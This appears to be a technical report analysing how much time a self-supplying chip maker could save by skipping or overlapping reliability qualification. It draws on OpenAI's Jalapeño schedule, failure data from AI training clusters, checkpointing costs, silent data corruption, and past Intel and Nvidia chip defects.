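OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is the closest real case to a self-supplying actor's processor. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026) reports that OpenAI currently plans to use the chip internally and not sell it to outside customers. The match is imperfect because other companies are involved. Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and TSMC makes the chip. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft will probably buy 40% of the output, and a buyer that large has its own reasons to ask for test results.

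OpenAI (2026) says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip. Shan and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis count about 16 months, starting from the hiring of the first team members. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual design time for such a chip at 18 to 24 months and suggests that Broadcom saved time by reusing logic from other projects. If the nine-month figure is comparable, OpenAI and Broadcom saved 9 to 15 months in design, while skipping a 1,000-hour test could save them at most 1.4 months.

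The table lists the later dates beside those for Nvidia's Rubin, a processor made for outside customers. Most of the dates come from Shan and colleagues. The tape-out dates are for the whole package.

| Date | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | Tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | |
| About May 2026 | First samples in the laboratory (inferred from three months of bring-up) | |
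| August 2026 | Revised version, B0, in the fab | First systems ship to customers |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | |
| 2027 | Production ramps up, with most output late in the year | |

Jalapeño's samples arrived about six months after tape-out, at the short end of the estimate above, and the first deployment was planned for about seven months after that. OpenAI did not mention stress tests in its announcement, but a 1,000-hour test that began in June 2026 would have ended in mid-July. Wafers for B0, a different version of the chip, were still in the fab in late August, although JEDEC's allowance for product families might let most of the results carry over to it.

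OpenAI also has a reason to wait for B0 that is unrelated to reliability. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do about 25% more work per watt than the first version. They say that data-centre electricity limits OpenAI more than money does, and chips can't compute until there is power to run them.

Nvidia went from tape-out to first shipments in about ten months, while OpenAI plans to take 13. Nvidia has far more experience and probably more influence with suppliers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having customers. It does suggest that a company that has to satisfy outside buyers can still move quickly. The date a cluster is ready may also depend on chips other than the processor. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, named a processor, a network chip and a switch among the parts of the Rubin platform in the fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped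 out*. If the switch is late, cutting six weeks from the processor's qualification won't make the cluster ready any sooner.

### Six weeks on a proven process

This example schedule is for a new chip on a process that an established foundry has already qualified. The first samples work, and the maker wants 100,000 packages. Wafers for volume production take 14 weeks (98 days), the short end of the range for advanced processes. Day 0 is the day high-temperature operating life (HTOL) testing begins.

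A maker that waits for the test result before ordering volume wafers gets them on day 140. A maker that orders them on day 0 and runs the test during production gets the result on day 42 and the wafers on day 98. A maker that skips the test also gets its wafers on day 98, which is six weeks sooner than if it had waited for the result but no sooner than if it had run the test during production.

The overlap leaves 56 days to spare. The margin would be 42 days with the 12-week average for all processes and 98 days with 20 weeks.

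Ordering wafers before the result is a mild form of risk production, in which a maker processes wafers before qualification is complete and accepts that it may have to scrap them. Commercial sellers have strong reasons to do this too, as Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that even a three-month delay "means billions of dollars". If sellers already start production before qualification ends, being free to skip the test gives a self-supplying actor hardly any lead over them.

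HTOL can also run during bring-up without delaying anything. Zihao Wang cites a 2024 survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% finished behind schedule. A design-tool company sponsored the survey, and respondents reported their own results, but the first figure is low enough that most makers will want to see the chip working before they order thousands of wafers. If engineers spent the first four weeks of a three-month bring-up getting the test boards and programs working, the 1,000 hours of HTOL would still end about three weeks before bring-up did.

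### When testing does hold up the chips

The six-week delay returns if the actor takes more risk and orders its volume wafers together with the first samples. All the chips then arrive at once, and a rule that no chip may run before the high-temperature operating life (HTOL) test ends keeps them in storage for 42 days. The actor can avoid this delay by dropping the rule but keeping the test, since the samples in the oven age faster than the installed chips. A seller would find this harder, because it can't switch off a customer's machines or lower their voltage when a sample fails.

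Someone inside the organisation may still insist on the rule. After its A100 systems were late and unreliable, Meta let the teams that would use new hardware block it from moving into production. These teams wanted proof that the machines worked, even though they had the same employer as the hardware engineers.

Ordering every wafer at tape-out is also expensive, more because of design errors than wear-out. If a processed wafer costs $20,000 (an assumption), the 2,500 wafers for 100,000 two-die packages cost $50 million, and at the survey's success rate the first version would need revision six times out of seven. Unlike a seller, a self-supplying actor can reduce this risk by changing its own software to work around the chip's errors. OpenAI's engineers ran several large models on Jalapeño's first version, so a first version with errors may still be usable.

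Testing also takes months if the actor runs its tests one after another. Four of the standard tests can last 1,000 hours each and temperature cycling can take 48 days, so all five take about 215 days in sequence and 48 days side by side. A shortage of test equipment could force the actor to test in sequence. Jalapeño draws about 700 watts, so 231 such chips under full load would need 160 kilowatts of power and matching cooling, about as much as a small cluster. A laboratory with room for only 77 chips would need three rounds and 125 days, which is longer than the wafers take to make. The actor could avoid this delay by buying the equipment before the chips arrive.

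Warm chips create a similar problem. By the earlier calculation, showing that no more than 0.1% of chips would wear out in four years at 72°C takes about 3,300 hours, or 138 days. That is 40 days longer than making the wafers, and packaging would take up only part of those 40 days. The actor could run its first chips cooler or install them while the samples are still being tested in the oven.

### What a failed test costs

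So far the chips have passed. A failure forces the maker to find the cause, change the design, make new masks, process new wafers and test again. Wang writes the expected delivery time as the time for a clean first pass plus, for each possible setback, its probability times the delay it causes:

E[T] = E[T first pass] + Σ P(setback) × E[delay | setback]

Suppose the fix, including masks, takes 60 days and the maker waits for the retest before using the repaired chips. The maker that waits at every stage needs 340 days: 42 for the failed test, 60 for the fix, 98 for new sample wafers, 42 for the retest and 98 for volume wafers. The maker that overlaps needs 242 days, because its repaired volume wafers also supply the samples for the retest. If p is the chance of failure, the expected time is 140 + 200p days for the maker that waits and 98 + 144p days for the one that overlaps. Packaging would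 lengthen every schedule.

The last column of the table gives the expected cost of scrapped wafers. On day 42 the 2,500 wafers are 43% of the way through the fab, so if their cost builds up evenly, a failure wastes $21 million.

| Chance that HTOL fails | Wait for the result | Overlap test and wafers | Skip the test | Expected scrap when overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 days | 105 days | 98 days | $1.1 million |
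| 10% | 160 days | 112 days | 98 days | $2.1 million |
| 30% | 200 days | 141 days | 98 days | $6.4 million |

At a 10% chance of failure, skipping the test looks 14 days faster than overlapping it with production. All of that advantage comes from the one case in ten in which the test would have found a fault, and in that case the maker that skips is installing faulty chips. The maker that overlaps can install them too. When it learns of the fault on day 42, it can let the wafers finish and run the chips gently as a stopgap while the fab makes better ones. It can therefore match the other maker's date every time, with the added benefit of knowing what is wrong with the chips.

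Besides staff and equipment, the test costs the maker the sample chips. At Israni's figure of $20,000 to $40,000 per lost module, a full set of about 500 chips costs $10 million to $20 million. At the same figure, 100,000 packages are worth $2 billion to $4 billion, so a 1% chance of a fault that ruined all of them would carry an expected loss of $20 million to $40 million, about twice what the samples cost. A fault that only shortened the chips' lives would cost less, so the comparison is closer for an actor with a short time horizon.

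Checking the samples early further reduces the time and work lost to a fault when qualification and production overlap. If a fault shows at the 168-hour measurement, the maker can start the fix on day 7 instead of day 42, and its wafers are only 7% of the way through the fab.

Nvidia's Blackwell processor recently had a fault that needed new masks. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, the package warped because parts of it expanded by different amounts as they heated. Nvidia changed the chip's metal layers and the bumps that connect it to the package, and reportedly started mass production of the revised version in late October 2024. Temperature cycling is meant to expose this kind of mismatch, which an operating-life test at constant temperature could miss.

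A fault in the metal layers is quicker to repair than one in the transistors. If the fab has held some wafers back after finishing the transistors, it can complete them with the new masks instead of starting from bare silicon. Assuming the metal layers take half the processing time, the repaired wafers arrive 49 days sooner. The spare wafers cost money and may never be needed, but they save more time than skipping HTOL would.

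### A new process in a newly built fab

An actor that builds its own fab has no wear-out data from a foundry. It has to run wafers with test structures and a working test chip, then wafers with samples of the real product, and then volume wafers. If each stage waits for a 1,000-hour test on the one before, the volume wafers leave the fab after 378 days. If the actor instead starts each stage as soon as the previous wafers come out, and tests those wafers in the meantime, the total falls to 294 days, which saves 84 days without dropping a test.

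Failures matter much more here because a new process is likely to have some. Suppose engineers need 30 days to change the recipe after a failed test. New wafers then take 98 days and the retest takes 42, so each failure adds 170 days if the actor waits for a pass before going on. If every attempt has the same chance p of failing, the expected number of failures before the first success is p/(1 − p), which gives an expected delay of 170 days at p = 50% and 340 days at two-thirds. The fast wafer-level tests could cut most of the 42 days from each round, but they can't shorten the 98 days needed for new wafers.

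The actor could recover much of this time by using more wafers to run four versions of the recipe through the fab together. If each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only 6% of the time, and the expected delay would drop from 170 days to about 11. Assuming independence is optimistic, since one dirty machine or one bad choice of material could spoil all four. Even so, the approach is in line with Negele's conclusion, though it might cost more than a commercial fab would accept.

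*ZettaLith* proposes a more extreme form of risk production. The processor's logic would be one simple structure repeated many times, and it would need only about 40% of the working die area that a full wafer yields. The design could therefore tolerate the poor yields of a young process, and the paper claims that it could use TSMC's A14 process a year or two before volume production. That would save far more than six weeks. But the spare area only makes up for dies that fail the final test. If the insulator made by an unfinished process breaks down after eight months, it does so in all the dies, including those that passed. ZettaLith also exists only as a design, and the foundry would have to agree to sell wafers from a process that it was still changing.

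Building the fab takes longer than any of this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and says that new capacity takes years to build. Assuming three years of construction, the 84 days saved by overlapping are about 6% of the time from groundbreaking to volume wafers. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify skilled people as the main bottleneck over the next decade. This shortage also limits overlap, because the engineers who interpret failed tests are often the ones who repair the process, and four recipes give them four sets of results to interpret.

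A shortage of fab capacity also changes what an actor loses in a failed gamble. If it can't buy replacements for 2,500 scrapped wafers, it loses the chips they would have become, whatever the wafers cost. An actor that already has an older, qualified chip could make that chip during the six weeks of testing, so by waiting it would lose only the difference between two generations of chip. An actor on its first chip has no qualified design to make during that time.

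### Is qualification a fixed physical delay?

One argument against rapid AI-driven growth in chipmaking is that no amount of intelligence can shorten certain steps, including reliability qualification. Even if AI systems did all the planning, design and analysis in a fab many times faster than people, concrete would still take weeks to cure, chemical reactions would run at the same speed, and engineers would still have to wait for slow faults to appear. They would also have to run real wafers, because nobody can fully simulate how thousands of process steps interact.

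The point about wafers fits the timeline, since every schedule above contains at least one 98-day block that the actor can't skip, and each repair adds all or part of another block.

Accelerated qualification tests already compress years of use into weeks, and better analysis could shorten them further. The data still have to come from physical tests, such as the three-week wire test. An actor with a new process therefore needs at least a few weeks for qualification, which can overlap with the much longer wait for wafers.

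Intelligence could also shorten the schedule by making failure less likely, and the actor would still run the full test. In the table above, a design team that cut the chance of failure from 30% to 5% would bring the expected date forward by 36 days under the overlapping plan, almost the length of the test.

The argument gets stronger as the other steps speed up. Wang gives a hypothetical example in which fabrication takes 20% of a chip project and work on the finished silicon, including qualification, takes 10%. In the middle scenario, AI tools shorten the project by 32%, mostly by speeding up design and verification. Fabrication and work on the finished silicon then make up 41% of the remaining time, up from 30%. The share for finished silicon alone rises only from 10% to 12%, and that includes bring-up, which faster software work can shorten. Most of the time that is hard to shorten with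 AI in this example is spent on fabrication.

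## What failure rates AI clusters already absorb

An actor that skips some tests, or runs its chips before testing finishes, will discover the weak chips in its own cluster. Operators of AI clusters already replace broken hardware and restart training runs several times a day, and their records show how much failure a large run can tolerate. The chips in those records had presumably passed their makers' normal qualification and screening, so less thoroughly tested chips would probably fail more often.

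### Interruptions and dead chips

Published failure rates for AI hardware vary widely, largely because operators count different events. Some count every interruption of a training run. The chips usually work in lockstep. Each processes some data, and they combine their results before starting the next step, so a fault in one chip stops the rest. Often a restart is enough to resume the run. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) in which restarting could resolve 73%.

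Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3 trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 54 days. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to wrong results from faulty hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts that cause at 1.4% of unexpected interruptions, which implies about 430 from all causes, or one every three hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that rate is probably too high for hardware alone, since it is slightly above the implied rate for all causes.

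*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 678 unexpected interruptions, or 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, compared with 17 or 18 for Llama 3. The job still spent 95 to 97% of its time training.

Far fewer chips have to be replaced. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory errors that the chips could no longer repair. Because there were so few replacements, the 95% confidence intervals for the annual rate are wide, at 0.1 to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1 to 3% for the H100s. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors over the same period, about 3,700 for each chip replaced.

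| Hardware and period | Event counted | Events a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Unexpected interruption of the run | 17 to 18 |
| Meta's later job: about 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruption of the run | 10.5 |
| Delta: 608 H100s, 146 days | Uncorrectable memory error | 9.9 |
| Delta: 448 A100s, 895 days | Uncorrectable memory error | 3.1 |
| Delta: 608 H100s, 146 days | GPU replaced | 0.8 |
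| Delta: 448 A100s, 895 days | GPU replaced | 0.4 |

Other operators report much higher figures, probably because they count whole machines and faults that a repair can fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1%, partly because engineers fixed recurring faults.

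### Which faults lie in the processor

Qualifying a processor addresses only faults in the processor itself. The table groups the causes of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list.

| What failed | Interruptions | Share | A year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host computer, software and maintenance | 169 | 24.9% | 2.6 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% | 2.4 |
| Drives and other devices on the server's internal bus | 152 | 22.4% | 2.4 |
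| Network, cables and stalled communication | 97 | 14.3% | 1.5 |
| Processor: faulty computing, wrong numbers, on-chip memory | 95 | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| Cooling and temperature sensing | 3 | 0.4% | Under 0.1 |

The processor's true share could be higher or lower. Some of the bus faults involved GPUs, and a faulty chip can show up as a communication stall. But 37 of the 95 processor interruptions came from seven servers, so there were fewer bad chips than interruptions.

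If less testing made processor faults ten times as common and changed nothing else, total interruptions would rise by a factor of about 2.3. If lost time rose in proportion, this job would lose 7 to 11% of its time instead of 3 to 5%. An actor might well accept that loss to get a cluster running earlier.

On Delta, many errors also came from parts other than the processor's arithmetic circuits. The small control processors on the A100s produced 3,857 errors, almost all of which left the GPU unusable until a reset. The H100s had three such errors, which the paper credits to tighter integration and better driver software. But the H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the A100s. They have 2.4 times as much memory, with the same number of spare rows to replace faulty ones. A self-supplying actor that buys its memory stacks will have most of these memory faults however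 it tests its own chips.

Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives no chip failure rate but identifies the CPU host, the ordinary computer that controls four TPUs, as the main obstacle to keeping these systems available. Google's optical switches let operators swap any block of 64 TPUs for another. An Ironwood system of 144 blocks can run four jobs of 32 blocks each and keep 16 blocks in reserve. These spares can replace blocks with failed TPUs as well as blocks with failed hosts.

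In a cluster of 100,000 chips, network failures alone would cause frequent interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if network links lasted five years on average, the first one would fail in less than half an hour.

### What failures cost a training run

To avoid starting again from the beginning, operators regularly save a copy of the run, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let C be the time the run pauses to save, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. A failure wipes out half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is

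loss = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest when T = √(2CM), which gives Young's formula:

loss = √(2C/M)

If 1% of 100,000 chips fail each year, one fails about every 8.8 hours. If each save takes one minute, saving every 32 minutes minimizes the loss at about 6%. At ten times the failure rate, the minimum loss is about 20%. The last column of the table adds a ten-minute restart after each failure, which the formula omits.

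| Chips failing each year | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost including restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 21.9 hours | 51 minutes | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 8.8 hours | 32 minutes | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| 3% | 2.9 hours | 19 minutes | 10.7% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 10 minutes | 19.5% | 38.5% |

The bottom row is rough, because the formula assumes that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures.

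Faster saves can make up for less reliable chips. Only the ratio of C to M matters in the formula, so an operator that cut the pause from 60 seconds to six could have ten times as many failures and still lose 6% of its time. Restarts would then take up more time than that, 19% at a 10% annual failure rate, however quick the saves are.

Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took ten minutes, after a lot of work to shorten it. They put the time between failures from all causes at 18 minutes, which leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Scaling up the failure rate from their 32,000-GPU job in proportion to the number of GPUs would give a failure only every 50 minutes, so larger clusters seem to fail more often per chip as well as in total. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an outside estimate of one failure every 30 minutes.

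They divide the GPUs into groups that each train on a share of the data. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue. The returning group contributes nothing to the step it missed but receives the same update as the others. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%. The team checked the model's final quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant loss.

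This design also reduces the training time lost to bad chips. If a cluster has a failure every 18 minutes, and processors failing at 1% a year cause a small part of those failures, a tenfold increase in the processor failure rate would shorten the interval to 13.8 minutes. Effective training time would then fall from 44% to 27% with ten-minute stalls, but only from 83% to 78% with three-minute stalls, counting only the stalls. An actor planning to install less-tested chips would therefore benefit from building this kind of recovery first.

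Young's formula also leaves out:

- The time it takes to notice a failure. A broken part can leave the run hanging without an error, and engineers then have to find it among thousands of servers.
- Parts that slow down without stopping. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns that begin with network congestion, and hardware faults can last much longer. In a lockstep run, every chip waits for the slowest.
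- Spare chips. *Story of Two GPUs* includes a simulated job on 800 GPUs in which cutting the recovery time from 40 minutes to five reduced the spares needed from 20% to 5%.
- Failures that come in bunches. The formula assumes a steady rate, but early failures are concentrated in a new cluster's first weeks.

Organisations have finished training runs under worse conditions than these. According to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE*, Meta spent 56% of its training time on OPT-175B, an earlier model, dealing with failures. Google lost much less. Jouppi and colleagues report 97% useful progress for training Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which used several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres.

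### Serving a finished model

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, tolerates dead chips much better, because each request needs only a few chips and the system can rerun it on others. Suppose 64 chips serve one copy of a model and a replacement copy takes ten minutes to load. If 1% of chips fail each year, a 100,000-chip cluster has a failure every 8.8 hours. Each failure idles 64 chips for ten minutes, and together the failures idle about 0.001% of the cluster's capacity. Even if nobody replaced the dead chips, the cluster would lose an average of 0.5% of its capacity over the first year, or about 5% at ten times the failure rate.

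An actor unsure of its chips could therefore use them for inference first and keep its older, proven chips for training.

### Wrong results without an error signal

Some faulty chips keep running and give wrong answers without raising an error, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect most memory, but much of a processor's arithmetic logic has no such protection. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the corruption to marginal defects, which come from ageing or from manufacturing faults missed in testing.

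Google, Meta and Alibaba have all reported silent data corruption in large fleets, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* notes that they studied CPUs, so their counts are a poor guide to AI processors. A summary of Meta's more recent work in ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices for modern accelerators, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. At one fault per thousand, a 100,000-chip cluster would have about 100 suspect chips.

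Operators have also counted incidents during training. The table scales each count to 100,000 chips running continuously.

| Record | Incidents | Time between incidents at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 | 35 hours |
| ByteDance's production training | 18, from 13 faulty GPUs | 19 hours |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 37, from seven servers | 15 hours |

ByteDance's figures come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, which covers 35 million GPU-hours. Meta's count of 37 includes runs that stopped because a calculation produced an invalid number. Google estimated that corruption would affect Gemini's training every week or two. All these figures exclude undetected corruption, and the operators ran different tests, so the agreement to within a factor of about two may be partly luck.

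### What a wrong number does to a model

During training, each chip works out how the model's parameters should change, and the run combines these changes, called gradients, across all the chips. One chip's error can therefore reach every copy of the model within a single step. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers had to use the parameters' position in the model to trace them back to the server that held them.

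An error that obvious is easier to deal with than a small one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the training of two small language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in the output of one part of the model on one chip and flipped four random bits in each. They then compared the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, with the loss in fault-free runs.

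Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which parts of the text the model attends to, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Faults in several other parts caused bigger jumps that mostly faded over the following steps. A monitor that checks only for sudden jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the most harmful errors.

The damage a bit flip does to a gradient depends on the gradient's size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 2^(2^j), which is a factor of 65,536 for j = 4. Flipping the same bit from 1 to 0 divides by that factor, which does little harm because the gradient then adds almost nothing to the sum. Small gradients have more zeros in the exponent, so they are more vulnerable. Xia and colleagues reduce the danger by multiplying the loss by a power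 of two, so that more flips shrink a gradient than enlarge it.

Random bit flips may not resemble the errors that a defective chip makes. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. It finds errors that affect several bits at once and line up with the groups of threads that the GPU processes together. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), researchers trained models on machines with real faults, so they didn't have to guess what the errors look like, but they couldn't choose where or when an error occurred. Xia and colleagues also assumed brief faults that don't recur, whereas the 37 interruptions that Meta traced to seven servers suggest that real faults often recur.

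### Why silent faults limit the shortcuts

A dead chip causes a predictable delay, which on the figures above is ten minutes to restart and about 16 minutes of repeated work. A silent fault can ruin all the training since the corruption began, because every checkpoint saved since then contains the damage.

At ByteDance's rate, a 100,000-chip run would have an incident every 19 hours. To lose no more than 6% of its time to incidents, the operator would have to detect each one and return to a clean checkpoint within about 70 minutes of the error. If poorer testing made incidents ten times as common, the limit would be seven minutes. These limits are pessimistic because many errors are harmless and need no rollback. But Salpekar and colleagues report that tracing the cause took from several hours to several days.

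The damage also grows with the size of the training run, since one bad chip in a 100,000-chip run can spoil the work of all the others. In inference, a bad chip spoils only the answers it helps produce, but wrong answers can pile up for weeks if nobody checks the chip, and they do further harm if the actor trains its next model on them.

Dropping the high-temperature operating life (HTOL) test would barely change the number of chips with hidden defects. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, there is a 79% chance that the test's 231 samples include no defective chips. Only screening removes such chips, so the actor should be much more reluctant to cut the final test and burn-in than HTOL.

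Ageing is the exception. As transistors age, they can slow down and deliver a signal too late, and the chip may then use the wrong value. An actor that reduces the speed margin to gain performance brings every chip closer to this failure, including chips that passed every screen. The measurements engineers take during HTOL can show how much the transistors have drifted, so they are more useful against ageing than against rare defects.

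### Screening and monitoring by the operator

Much of the screening can take place in the data centre. *Proactive prevention* (Ketkar and abhijithmp) describes what Google Cloud does with GPUs it buys from Nvidia. New and repaired machines go through diagnostics, heat and mechanical stress, burn-in, and then tests of storage, computing and networking. Google also runs real training and inference jobs on them and looks for wrong results. This takes from a few hours to several days, and two days is 0.14% of a four-year life. Later, Google periodically scans idle machines and uses data from running ones to predict faults.

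Google Cloud's account is partly promotional and gives no failure rates, so it can't show how many faults get through. Nor can any test before a chip enters service catch faults that develop later. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, from Amazon, describes healthy machines that begin to corrupt data during a long training job because of ageing or latent defects. Heavy use can itself bring out a defect that passed the manufacturer's stress tests, according to *LLM-PRISM*. An operator therefore has to keep checking, and several methods are cheap enough to run during training:

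- Ironwood's vector unit repeats a random sample of its calculations on different circuits, using moments when those circuits would be idle, and compares the answers. Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed. The check has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method missed.
- ByteDance's AEGIS first looks for signs of corruption with a light check, and runs a definitive test only when it finds one. It slowed training by 0.86%, which adds up to about 13 days over four years.
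- *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes looking for suspicious parameter updates and recomputing the latest training step when one appears.
- Meta runs the same training steps several times on a single server, with every source of randomness removed, and compares the resulting checkpoints.

The protection that Xia and colleagues designed adds more running time, between 1.65 and 6.76%, because it calculates the queries and keys twice. A self-supplying actor can choose among all these methods, but it has to design any self-test circuits into the chip before tape-out. Ironwood also has a self-test engine inside its matrix units that runs at the factory, during burn-in in the data centre, and in service.

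Burn-in can miss GPUs that run slowly without failing. *GUARD* describes a system for finding these GPUs by monitoring performance during training and testing servers separately.

Removing the worst machines can make a cluster much more reliable. In an analysis of Delta's GPUs, excluding those with the most errors of each type raised the average time between errors on a server from 67 to 190 hours. The BlueLM engineers keep machines that have failed before out of large runs, even after repair, because such machines tend to fail again. At Meta, faulty GPU computing fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth after engineers fixed particular faults and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs. An actor that skipped part of its early-failure screening could probably recover some of the lost quality this way, though it would see more failures in the first few weeks.

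### Why a fleet can't warn of its own wear-out

Isolating bad machines works when a minority of chips are weak, but not against wear-out, which can affect most of them. A company that has sold a chip for years can look for wear-out in its earliest customers' machines, where it should appear before it reaches newer ones. An actor that installs 100,000 new chips at once has no older ones to learn from.

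Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, and 1% a year fail at random. Suppose also that a flaw in the manufacturing process will wear out another 1% by the end of the second year, with a Weibull shape parameter (β) of 5. In the first year, about 1,000 chips fail at random and only 31 wear out. The random count typically varies by about 32 from year to year, so the flaw wouldn't be noticeable in the first-year total. By the end of the third year, about 7,350 chips have worn out, and by the end of the fourth, about 27,500. During the fourth year, one chip wears out every 26 minutes on average.

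| End of year | Chips worn out so far | Random failures so far, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 7,350 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 27,500 | 4,000 |

The random failure figures are approximate because they don't account for chips that have already failed. Engineers could detect the problem earlier by cutting open the dead chips and finding the same damage in 31 of them, but they would have to examine most of the first year's failures. On-chip monitors such as ring oscillators could reveal transistor ageing sooner, but might miss insulator breakdown.

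Installing a pilot group six months early wouldn't help much either. By the time 1,000 pilot chips were two years old, about ten would have worn out and 20 would have failed at random, and the main cluster would already be 18 months old. HTOL samples left in the oven would reveal the flaw much sooner. After 455 hours, equivalent to four years at 55°C on the usual assumptions, about 63 of the 231 samples would have failed.

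## Hidden defects and organisations that set their own standard

An oven test reveals a flaw only if it stresses the weak part the way real use will. Intel and Nvidia have both sold chips that passed normal qualification and then failed in customers' machines because of problems that standard tests are bad at catching. Organisations that set their own requirements, such as SpaceX, NASA and Microsoft, are a better guide to what a self-supplying actor would do. Some have dropped long-established tests, while others have made theirs harsher.

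### Three faults that passed qualification

| Chips | Weak point | Time from first sale to the maker's announcement | Share affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia laptop graphics processors and chipsets (2008) | Joint between the chip and its package | More than a year | Nvidia gave no figure | Over $400 million in charges |
| Intel 6-series chipset (2011) | One transistor in a clock circuit | About three weeks | About 5% within three years, by Intel's estimate | About $1 billion, including lost sales |
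| Intel 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors (2024) | A clock circuit inside the cores | 21 months | Disputed | Two extra years of warranty; Intel gave no total |

In July 2008, Nvidia said it would set aside $150 million to $200 million to repair and replace laptop chips that were failing at higher than normal rates, and it took further charges over the next two years. It blamed a weak combination of materials in the chip and its package, and the way laptops were cooled and used, but said it had not found a root cause. The technology press pointed to the solder bumps that join the chip to its package. According to these reports, the resin around the bumps softened when the chip got hot and stopped supporting them, and repeated heating and cooling then cracked the solder.

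A slow oven cycle poorly reproduces the uneven heating that a laptop goes through several times a day. Some laptop makers responded with software that ran the fans more to keep the chips cooler and their temperature steadier. Large AI packages have the same kind of joint over a much bigger area, and an operator that owns both the chips and the building could increase cooling in the same way within hours.

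Intel stopped shipping its 6-series chipset, which connected the processor to disks and other devices, three weeks after the first computers that used it went on sale. A transistor in the clock circuit for four of the six disk ports had a very thin gate insulator, and the design put too much voltage across it. The leakage current could grow over time until the ports failed. Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and to lose $300 million in sales.

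Bad luck with the samples can't explain why qualification missed this. If 5% of the chips would fail within three years and the test represented three years of use, all 231 samples would have had about a one in 140,000 chance of passing. Either the test didn't speed up this transistor's ageing, or nobody checked the ports closely enough afterwards. Computer makers first reported the fault, and Intel then reproduced it in its own laboratory. A self-supplying actor has no customers who test its chips independently, so it would probably have noticed the fault later.

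The other two ports worked normally, and Intel soon resumed selling the faulty chipset to computer makers whose machines didn't use the four affected ports. An actor with one kind of server could also have avoided the defect more easily, by moving its cables to the working ports.

The desktop processors took far longer to diagnose. Intel began selling the 13th generation in October 2022 and the 14th a year later, and reports of crashes built up over the following months. In July 2024, Intel said its microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor, had been requesting too high a voltage. In September it explained that voltage and heat had aged a clock circuit inside the cores until its signal shifted. Intel's updated microcode capped the voltage but couldn't repair chips that had already aged.

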